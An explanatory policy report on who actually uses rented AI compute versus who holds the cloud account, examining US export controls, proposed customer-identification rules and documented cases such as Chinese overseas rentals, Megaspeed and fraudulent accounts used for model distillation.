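# Account holders and actual users of rented AI compute

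## Who is the account holder, and who is the user?

Companies, universities and research groups that train AI models often rent computing power instead of buying it. The chips sit in a data center run by a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the customer reaches them over the internet. In the most basic form of the service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies raw computing power and the customer chooses what software to run on it. The account holder is the company, university or person that signs the contract and pays the bill. The actual user is the individual who starts or directs work under that account. The two are often different, as when an engineer runs jobs under her employer's account or a visiting researcher runs them under the host university's.

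The difference between the account holder and the user rarely matters commercially, since the provider gets paid either way. It matters to governments that want to control who can train large AI models, because providers that check their customers usually check only the account holder.

### Why governments care, and the terms they use

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, but renting is a way to use the same chips without shipping them. Policy researchers Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the controls of the time did not stop Chinese entities from using restricted chips through a cloud provider. They advised against a general ban on such access, partly because they thought the models of 2023 did not yet pose risks that would justify one.

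The US government has since taken a harder line. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on foreign data centers that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bureau's stated worry is that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Scale is central to the argument because, as Heim and Egan noted, a handful of chips in Chinese hands would add little to what China already has at home.

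Under US export law, an export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination or recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, and BIS can change how it judges applications without changing who must apply. It did so in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau.

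Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on it, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

A foreign person is an individual who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee or asylee. The term also covers any entity not organised under US law.

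These terms depend on different facts. A person's legal status or a company's place of incorporation determines whether they are a "foreign person", regardless of where they are, while a destination is a place. Some chip rules instead apply a headquarters test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A single user of rented compute can easily meet one of these tests but not another.

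### The layers of a cloud account

Suppose a US software company rents 512 AI chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours, to train a language model. One of its engineers starts the job. AWS's contract and technical documentation are public, and other large providers have broadly similar arrangements.

The first layer is the contract and the billing account. AWS's standard customer agreement (2026) requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment, which seems to be normal for the industry. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making US providers identify their foreign customers. Commenters had told the agency that providers collect no uniform set of data but usually require an email address and a payment method. A company that wants 512 scarce chips will probably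 also have to talk to a salesperson, so the provider may well know more about it than the minimum.

The AWS agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether the person acting is an employee, contractor, agent or "End User". AWS defines an End User as anyone who uses the services under the account, directly or through another user. The customer does not have to identify any of these people.

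Most sizeable companies then divide their account into sub-accounts. One might serve the research team and another the public website, with both grouped under a single organisation. The training job runs in the research sub-account, from which the provider can learn which budget the job belongs to but little else.

Inside the sub-account, the customer's administrator can create individual logins. AWS logs requests made to its services, and AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* gives a sample entry with an account number, a type of identity and the user name "Alice". An administrator chose that name and could equally have chosen "gpu-user-7", so AWS can't tell from it who the person is. The type of identity is the only identity field that such an entry must include.

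Larger customers mostly avoid creating individual AWS logins, as AWS's *Identity providers and federation* recommends. With single sign-on, employees instead sign in through the company's own identity system, typically the staff directory that also controls their email. That system confirms the employee's identity, and AWS issues temporary credentials for a "role", a bundle of permissions such as "may start training jobs". According to AWS's *IAM identities and credentials*, a role is meant for anyone who needs it, "instead of being uniquely associated with one person". The customer can send some facts about the employee with the sign-in (AWS's examples are cost center, job title and locale), but the rest of the record stays in the company's directory.

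Programs also use credentials to rent compute. For a training run that lasts weeks, an engineer usually submits code, and an automated system with its own service account rents the machines, launches the job and restarts it when a chip fails. The provider's log then identifies the automated system. Other programs use access keys, which are long strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. The AWS agreement forbids customers to sell or transfer their credentials, but it expressly lets them disclose private keys to agents and subcontractors working on their behalf. A customer can therefore give a key to people outside the company without breaching the agreement.

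A reseller may stand between the provider and the customer. Ordinary AWS customers may not resell the service, but authorised resellers can, and AWS's licence terms for the resellers' customers allow a reseller to hand over the account keys. The person running the job is then at least two steps from the provider, because the reseller deals with the customer and the customer deals with its own staff and contractors. Bureau of Industry and Security officials were particularly concerned about foreign resellers because they "might not track identity".

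Universities usually add a job queue. A researcher logs in to the university's computing cluster with a campus user name and submits a short script that describes the job. A program called a scheduler (Slurm is a common one) holds the job until enough chips are free, then charges the time to a project, often a professor's grant. If the university owns the machines, it is both provider and customer. If it rents some or all of them from a cloud company, that company may see only the scheduler's credential, so the work of several hundred researchers can look like one customer's activity.

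### What the provider sees and what only the customer sees

| Layer | What the provider sees | What only the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and bill | Customer's name, email address, payment method, billing country | Who wanted the compute, and for whom |
| Sub-account | Account number, spending, amount of compute | Which team and project it serves |
| Individual login | A label chosen by the customer, a network address | The person behind the label: employer, nationality, location |
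| Single sign-on | A role, a session name, any details the customer passes on | The person's full directory entry |
| Shared key or service account | Which key or program made the request | Who holds the key, or who set the program going |
| Reseller | The reseller and the accounts it manages | The reseller's customer knows its own users; the reseller may not |
| University queue on rented machines | The scheduler's credential, total compute | User name, project and sponsor for each job |

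The provider's best information is about the quantity of compute used. It has to measure usage to send a bill, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that it also needs the data to manage its machines and meet its service commitments. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics are enough to calculate how much compute each customer has used. *Governing Through the Cloud* also concludes that providers could probably tell a large training run from large-scale use of a finished model. In the example, AWS can therefore know that somebody trained something on 512 chips for three weeks, and which company paid. But these measurements are all per customer, so they don't identify the engineer.

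The network address is weak evidence of a user's location because it belongs to the last machine the connection passed through. If a customer routes its remote staff through an office server in Ohio, engineers in Shenzhen and Cleveland will both appear to be in Ohio. AWS would learn more by reading the customer's files, but it promises not to access customers' content except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law.

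Customers can make the provider's log more informative. An administrator can require people to state a "source identity" before they take on a role, and AWS then records it with each later action. Similarly, according to AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026), an optional setting on AWS's machine-learning service makes the log record the specific user who performed an action, not just the role. This gives the provider a more stable pseudonym, in the form of a user ID that points to a directory. If the customer runs the directory, someone there has to look up whose ID it is.

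The customer may not know offhand who is using its account. In the software company, the personnel department has the engineer's passport details, the IT department knows her login, and her manager knows that she started the job, but possibly nobody has put these facts together. A university may know less, because its file on a guest can consist of the guest's name and email address and the name of the professor who asked for the login.

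### Four relations and four cases

How much the account holder knows, and how far anyone can rely on its answers, depends largely on its relation to the user.

An employee is the easiest user to identify, because the employer has checked identity papers, pays a salary and directs the work. A contractor is also paid to work on the account holder's business, but may live anywhere and may come through an agency that chose the person and keeps the records. A collaborator belongs to another institution and has their own research aims. The account holder lends them computing power, often for free, and may have little say in what they run. Finally, the user may be an undisclosed third party who supplies the money and decides what to train, while the account holder acts as a front to conceal this.

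The AWS agreement makes the customer responsible for employees, contractors and collaborators alike. An honest account holder may keep careless records but will normally tell the provider who is using the account if asked, whereas a front has a strong reason to lie. The contract is of limited help against fronts. AWS has customers declare that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a sanctions or restricted-party list, but a company can have its headquarters in China without being on any such list.

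Four cases cover these relations, and later sections test each set of rules against them:

- Case A: a Chinese citizen on a work visa, employed by a US company in the United States.
- Case B: a contractor who lives in China and works for a US company.
- Case C: a professor at a Beijing university who has a guest login at a US university.
- Case D: a US-registered front company that rents compute for a firm headquartered in China.

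Each of them could be running the same 512-chip job. The engineer in case A is a foreign person, though she would stop being one on the day she became a permanent resident. Her employer, her workplace and the account holder are all American, and the provider cannot use its log to distinguish her from a colleague who is a US citizen.

The notable feature of case B is that the user is in China. Most people living in China are foreign persons under US law, but an American citizen who has moved to Shanghai is not, and he could also be the user in case B. The provider might notice a Chinese network address, unless the company's own systems hide it.

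The professor in case C works for a Chinese institution, whether he logs in from Beijing or from a borrowed office on the American campus. The account holder is a US university, which has probably recorded his affiliation somewhere, even if only in a colleague's email requesting the login.

Of the four cases, Case D has the most legitimate-looking paperwork. The front company is organised under US law, so the account holder is not a foreign person. Its email address works and it pays its bills. If the Chinese firm's engineers connect through a server in the United States, everything the provider sees is consistent with a small American start-up training its first model.

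## What is known about people running workloads through someone else's account?

In the publicly known cases, most of the computing power went to Chinese companies that rented it under their own names from data centers in Southeast Asia and Japan, which was generally lawful until November 2026. US prosecutors have also exposed North Korean impostors working remotely for US companies, and the AI company Anthropic has found thousands of fraudulent accounts, but neither the impostors nor the people behind those accounts are known to have trained models on rented chips. There is almost no public information about the employees, contractors and guest researchers in cases A to C.

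### Chinese companies renting abroad

The best-documented rentals are of whole clusters of chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, signed a $1.2 billion contract with a cloud company in Japan to use 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

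ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a larger project in Malaysia. According to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which relays another Wall Street Journal report, the company is working with a provider called Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Nvidia systems for more than $2.5 billion. Each system holds 72 chips, for a total of about 36,000. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* notes that Aolani previously operated only about $100 million worth of hardware. Nearly all of its equipment would therefore serve ByteDance, so Aolani almost certainly knows who its customer is.

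These deals don't fit neatly into the four relations. The Chinese company holds the account itself, and the users are presumably its own engineers, whereas in case D a front company hides its client from the provider. If anyone doesn't know who is using the chips, it is the firm that sold them to the provider, or the US government. Checks on individual users would have added little, because the contract already named the company that wanted the compute.

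Tan says such rentals were legal under US law at the time, even when the chips were in the United States. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule changed this for large rentals from foreign data centers.

Tan thinks a deal of this size, 2,300 Blackwell chips, provides enough compute to adapt a leading model but far too little to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 weaker Nvidia chips. V3 was competitive with leading US models when it came out in December 2024.

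Some Chinese institutions have instead obtained cloud services through an intermediary. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services. In August 2024 Reuters reported the same number after reviewing Chinese tender documents, and found that some of the buyers obtained AWS services through Chinese intermediaries. One was Shenzhen University, which spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. At AWS's list prices then, that would have bought a few thousand chip-hours, compared with about 258,000 for the three-week training job described earlier.

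The Shenzhen purchase is probably the closest documented match to case D, where the user is hidden, because AWS may have known only the intermediary. But the purchase was lawful, and the university published the tender. A private company buying the same way would leave no public record like this.

There is much less evidence about Chinese companies renting compute inside the United States. Tan thinks it probably happens, but suggests that these companies prefer data centers in other countries because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence at home. There seems to be no well-documented example of a US-registered front company renting a large cluster for a Chinese firm.

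### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming business 7Road, is the largest and most disputed case. It buys Nvidia hardware, operates data centers in Indonesia and Malaysia, and rents chips to customers that include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Thairath Online, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of hardware, or around 136,000 chips, from 2023 to November 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. In this report's terms, Megaspeed is a provider and Alibaba is one of its account holders.

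Press coverage often conflates two suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that it moved chips into China, which would be smuggling. The other is that it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and let Chinese companies use them remotely, which was generally lawful at the time.

Much of the public discussion goes back to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025), which reported that US officials were examining whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies sidestep the controls. Cherney of Reuters summarised the investigation as saying that Megaspeed sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, then wrote to the Commerce Department about "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries", but his letter relies on the newspaper's investigation, so it is not independent evidence. The suspicion of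 remote access was still current by November 2026, and NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported it.

The official investigation concerns possible diversion of the chips themselves, and the joint statement about it from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) does not address rented access. According to the statement, Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

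On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not assert that any diversion had occurred, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges.

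The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, is also listed. Alibaba called that listing "erroneous" and denied diverting restricted chips, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had released Alice Huang because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

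The main public evidence for smuggling by Megaspeed is a gap between the number of chips it imported and the capacity of the data centers it has disclosed, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The missing chips could be in China, in storage, or in data centers that the company has not disclosed. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion. A published count of the chips by serial number and location would do more to settle the matter than further reporting on the company's contracts.

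Those contracts are worth more than the imports. Internal records show $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US controls on China, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The total doesn't measure the value of chips in use by Chinese companies, because a contract may never lead to a delivery and the same hardware can appear in both a purchase and a later sale or lease.

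Megaspeed's ownership is also in doubt, and may matter more legally than who used its chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed, though financing alone doesn't make one company the parent of another. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, exporters would have needed a licence to supply Megaspeed with advanced chips, regardless of who used them.

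### Workers hired under false identities

A company can also be wrong about who its employees are. The US Justice Department has brought a series of cases against people who helped North Korean IT workers use stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at US companies. Most of the workers' wages go to the North Korean government.

In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states, where helpers keep company laptops so that workers abroad appear to be in the United States. One of the schemes had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 US companies. In July a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that involved 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In November the department announced five guilty pleas in cases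 affecting more than 136 companies. One of the five, the Ukrainian Oleksandr Didenko, received a five-year sentence in February 2026.

All of this was illegal when it happened, since it involved fraud, identity theft and sanctions violations. As far as the companies knew, the impostors were employees or contractors, so these cases resemble case B with a false name and address. Their personnel files described other people, and any rule that relies on an account holder's staff records would repeat such errors.

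The cases provide less information about compute, because the charges concern wages, stolen data and cryptocurrency. In one case, a worker abroad gained access to files, including technical data under US arms-export controls, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A software engineer at such a company may well be able to start jobs on its cloud account too, but prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had done so.

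### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

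These campaigns gave the companies access to a finished model. The companies did not rent chips and could not have used the accounts to run software of their choice. Anthropic said the accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is different from breaking export law. The figures and the attribution come from Anthropic.

The campaigns do show how well a third party can hide behind many small customers. Accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which is unremarkable for a business user. Anthropic said one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. Anthropic identified the campaigns from patterns across accounts and from data attached to the requests, which sometimes led to particular researchers.

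An IaaS provider that has promised not to read its customers' content would struggle to copy this method. But a large training job is harder to split up than a set of chatbot questions, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Tan warns that a determined customer could still spread training across several data centers to hide how much compute it uses in total.

In at least one proven case, someone obtained rented compute on a large scale under misleading names, though the case had nothing to do with China or AI. Charles Parks, of Nebraska, opened accounts with two cloud providers under several personal and company names, used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine cryptocurrency, and did not pay for it. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. Unpaid bills that large are bound to attract a provider's attention. The front company in case D would not attract attention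 this way, because it pays on time.

### Employees, students and guest researchers

There seems to be no public case of a foreign employee, student or collaborator running a restricted AI workload through the account of a legitimate company or university. The closest examples each lack an essential part of this description.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as an engineer at Google in California, resembles the employee in case A. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. The convictions did not concern the use of the machines' computing power. Similarly, the controversy over China-based engineers who maintained US defence cloud systems for Microsoft concerned access to sensitive systems, not model training.

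The best university example dates from 2014, when the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The work used more than $150,000 of computing time and produced bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher had legitimate access and connected remotely, in one instance through a server in Europe. The universities found out, which suggests that large, unusual jobs can be detected. But mining software is easy to recognise as misuse. A professor in Beijing who trains a language model on an American cluster may be harder to notice, because his hosts may be doing the same kind of work.

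For small jobs, the lack of cases is very weak evidence that the practice is rare, since the provider and the account holder may not know who ran them. More importantly, a guest's training job often broke no law or university rule, so nobody had a reason to investigate it, and it would not appear in a court record even if many colleagues knew about it.

Large jobs are harder to run through someone else's account, because somebody has to pay for 512 chips running for three weeks, or other researchers have to wait while the job occupies them. Chinese companies also had little reason to try. Tencent could contract openly for 15,000 chips in Japan, while borrowing a few hundred through an employee or a friendly professor would have been slow and risky. The record up to 2026 therefore comes from a period when companies could rent chips openly. If the new rule prevents that, the incentive to rent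 them covertly will grow, and the scarcity of past cases will be a poor guide to future use.

### Which route carries the most compute?

| Route | Known cases | Scale | Lawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting in its own name | INF Tech, Tencent, ByteDance | About 53,300 chips, including planned ones | Generally yes |
| Chinese institution buying through an intermediary | Shenzhen University and others | About $28,000 in the Shenzhen purchase | Generally yes |
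| Megaspeed | Rentals to Alibaba; suspected smuggling | About 136,000 chips imported; Chinese customers' share unknown | Rentals generally yes; smuggling no |
| Employee or contractor under a false identity | North Korean IT workers | Hundreds of companies; no known AI training | No |
| Genuine employee, contractor or collaborator | None found for restricted AI workloads | Unknown | Would depend on the job and the user |
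| Fraudulent accounts for access to models | Anthropic's three campaigns | About 24,000 accounts; no rented chips | Broke Anthropic's terms; legality less clear |

Companies that rent for their own use account for nearly all of the known compute, even without counting Megaspeed. Reporters find such deals more easily, because billion-dollar contracts and server shipments leave records that a job in a university queue does not. But this bias probably can't explain the whole difference. Matching the 53,300 chips in just three reported deals would take about a hundred unnoticed jobs of 512 chips each, all running at once.

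## Whom must a provider identify under customer-verification rules?

The United States appears to have no general rule in force that makes cloud providers verify who their customers are. The closest is a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 but seems never to have finalized. It would have made providers identify foreign account holders and the people who own or control them, but not the employees, contractors or guests who use the account.

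### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who obtain accounts. The order was mainly aimed at hackers who rent American servers, attack American networks from them, and switch servers before investigators catch up. Commerce asked for early comments that September, but no rule followed for about two years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

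In October 2023, President Biden expanded Commerce's task to cover AI. In Executive Order 14110, he directed the department to make US providers report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identities of their own customers. BIS proposed a single rule to implement both executive orders.

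The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. The proposal is not yet binding, but BIS could still finalize the part on customer identification because Trump's own 2021 order appears to remain in force.

### "Foreign users" and foreign customers

The 2021 order concerns a foreign person who "obtains an Account", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the binding part of its proposal the same way. In the proposal's introduction, BIS described the order more broadly, as authority to verify the identity of "foreign users of U.S. IaaS products". Read literally, that phrase would include a contractor in Shenzhen who logs in to an American company's account.

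The rules define an account as a "formal business relationship" for providing IaaS products, and a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account. An engineer who gets a login from her employer has no contract with AWS, so she is not a customer, however much compute she uses.

The provider would also have to identify a customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25% of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. BIS asked for comments on what substantial control should mean. A chief executive presumably has it, but an engineer who decides what to train on 512 chips probably doesn't, because she controls only how the company uses its account.

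Under BIS's proposal, a foreign customer is any customer that is not a US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law and "any person located in the United States". A Chinese citizen working in California on a visa would therefore be a US person under the proposal, although she is a foreign person under BIS's export rules. A US company's branch in Shanghai would also be a US person.

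The provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claims to be a US person. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the provider has no further duty to verify them.

The duty to identify customers would extend to resellers. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to supply the service to a third party. The US provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and would have 30 days to drop any that failed to correct known problems. BIS treated US resellers as providers. Each seller would therefore identify its own buyer, and the checks would end with the last party that contracts for the compute.

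### What the provider would collect, and when

The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the places from which the customer would use the service. If the customer is a company, the provider would also collect its country of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners, who would go through the same checks. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

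The provider could use documents or other methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It would have to verify the customer before opening the account. Confusingly, BIS also told providers to set terms for customers who use an account while a check is pending, and asked commenters whether it should allow such use at all. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

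Some of these records would concern actual users. The provider would log the network addresses that people used to reach or administer a foreign customer's account, with the date and time of each access. But BIS wanted the log as evidence that the customer still controlled the account, and the provider would not have to find out who was using each address. If a provider could not verify a company in the usual way, it might also have to seek information about individuals connected to the account, "including signatories". BIS did not define "signatory", but the word most naturally means someone who signs for the company, which would exclude most people with a login.

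Separately, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. This duty would apply if the provider knew of the transaction or deliberately ignored the signs. The report would identify the foreign customer or its foreign owner, but not the people who ran the job, and would describe the training run, including its dates, the number of computing operations and the security around the finished model.

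BIS postponed setting a size threshold for models. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, suggested 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. The 512-chip job described earlier, run for three weeks on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than a two-hundredth of that threshold.

### The four cases under the proposed rule

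| Case | Must the provider identify the actual user? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese engineer at a US company in the US | No | Her employer is the customer, and she counts as a US person while she is in the country |
| B: Contractor in China for a US company | No | The contractor has no contract with the provider, and the customer is a US entity |
| C: Beijing professor with a US university login | Almost certainly not | The university is the customer, and a free guest login is hard to call a formal business relationship |
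| D: US front company for a Chinese firm | Only the people who own or control the front | They may be foreign beneficial owners, but the provider depends heavily on the front to disclose them |

The answers for cases A and B are the same even if the US company has a foreign owner. If a Canadian in Toronto owned 30% of it, the provider would have to identify that shareholder but would still learn nothing about the engineer or the contractor.

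Case C is more complicated if the university owns its computing cluster. BIS defined an IaaS provider as any US person that offers computing on which people can run their own software, even if the offering is "complimentary". A university that gives guests free time on its cluster arguably fits. If it were a provider and the professor were its customer, it would have to verify his identity whenever he signed up from Beijing.

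BIS probably did not intend the rule to cover universities. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, and reached the higher figure by counting American telecommunications resellers. The estimate does not include universities. A university that sells cluster time to outside institutions would have more reason to worry, because it would have contracts and paying customers.

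In case D, whom the provider must identify depends on who owns the Chinese firm's front company on paper. If a Chinese executive abroad owns it openly, the provider must identify that executive. If an American resident holds the shares on paper, the front can report a single American owner, and the provider would have to discover that someone else was in control. The provider would have little to check the reported owner against, because the United States has no public register of beneficial owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted US-formed companies from reporting their owners even to the government.

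Alternatively, the front could be an independent business that passes the compute on for a fee. It would then be a US reseller and would itself have to identify the Chinese firm. It is unlikely to do so honestly, because it exists to conceal that firm.

The training report might help, because training "on behalf of" a foreign firm counts even when an American company holds the account. But the provider would need a reason to suspect the arrangement. BIS also exempted accounts "opened for use by" US persons from all the rules, including the reporting requirement, so a provider that believed the front company's paperwork could conclude it had nothing to report.

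### How the industry responded

Commenters said surprisingly little about employees and other end users. The most direct remark came from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, which feared that the training reports would require providers to investigate "nearly anyone who may conceivably use" the services under a customer's account.

SIIA probably overstated the duty. It quoted the definition as covering any "usage of services" by or for a foreign person, but the published rule text covers a "transaction", which BIS defined as a transfer of value. An employee who starts a computing job for her company is not normally buying anything from the provider. SIIA's worry makes more sense for accounts that serve foreign clients. SIIA asked BIS to limit the duty to cases where a foreign person's own use of the service leads to a large model being trained, but such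 a rule could cover a foreign employee more easily than BIS's wording.

Other objections concerned what providers can find out. BSA said that asking where a customer will use the service is impractical, because one customer may connect from dozens of places at once. It also said that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* added that providers generally cannot see what their customers run. These points are consistent with the public AWS documentation, and they would be stronger objections to a rule about individual users.

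Privacy law could also be an obstacle. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2024) pointed out that many foreign privacy laws protect employees' user names and the network addresses they connect from. An American provider that collected this information from a German customer's staff might have to justify doing so under European law. The Chamber was objecting to checks on customers, and a duty to identify every user would mean collecting much more of this data.

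The most common objection was that criminals would lie. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts and smaller cloud companies, cited a 2023 report in which the president's telecommunications security advisory committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American servers. The committee's members are mostly industry executives, so it was not disinterested, but the argument is plausible for hacking. An attacker may need only a cheap server for an hour, and can pay with a stolen card or break into someone else's account.

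Customers renting compute for large training runs find it harder to stay anonymous, because renting 512 chips for three weeks will probably cost more than half a million dollars. BSA criticized the proposal but accepted that customer identification could play "an important role" in overseeing AI if BIS aimed it at the most capable models. Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) also gave the proposal qualified support.

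CCIA (2024) and ten other associations preferred another part of BIS's proposal, which would exempt providers from identity checks, though not from training reports, if they ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. Such a programme would monitor for suspicious behaviour regardless of who the customer claimed to be, so it could expose an unauthorised user in an honest company's account, which a check on the company would miss. But it works best when the behaviour itself looks suspicious, and a training job in case C may look much like an ordinary one.

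Industry groups also disputed the cost. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared the government's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per customer with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. SIIA estimated that the checks would cost the cloud industry $2.5 billion a year, assuming it spent the same share of revenue on them as banks do. Both comparisons probably overstate the cost to cloud providers, because banks also investigate where their customers' money comes from. But 20 minutes seems optimistic for tracing the owners of an unfamiliar foreign company. The coalition also argued that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without checking everyone, so exempting Americans would save less work than it appears to.

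Amazon warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Universities seem to have stayed out of the debate, perhaps because the proposal placed its duties on sellers of cloud services and they didn't think it affected them. But they have objected to similar work under a different BIS rule. In comments on that rule, AAU, APLU and COGR, which represent American research universities, complained of having to analyse for themselves who owns and controls other organisations.

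### How bank law treats people who use someone else's account

The proposal was modeled on laws against money laundering, as the think tank ITIF noted in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021). Banks have faced the problem of shared accounts longer than cloud companies have, and American bank law has different rules for different kinds of users.

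Under the customer identification rule of 2003, a US bank must identify each customer, normally the person or company that opens an account. The bank collects a name, an address, an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth, and verifies the customer's identity within a reasonable time before or after opening the account. BIS borrowed much of this structure but applied it only to foreigners. Banks check Americans too, so they don't first have to work out who is foreign.

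A 2016 Treasury rule also requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of it and one person with significant responsibility for running it. BIS kept the 25% threshold but extended the second requirement to anyone with substantial control. Under the bank rule, a private non-profit university only has to name one senior official, and a public university is generally exempt as part of a state government.

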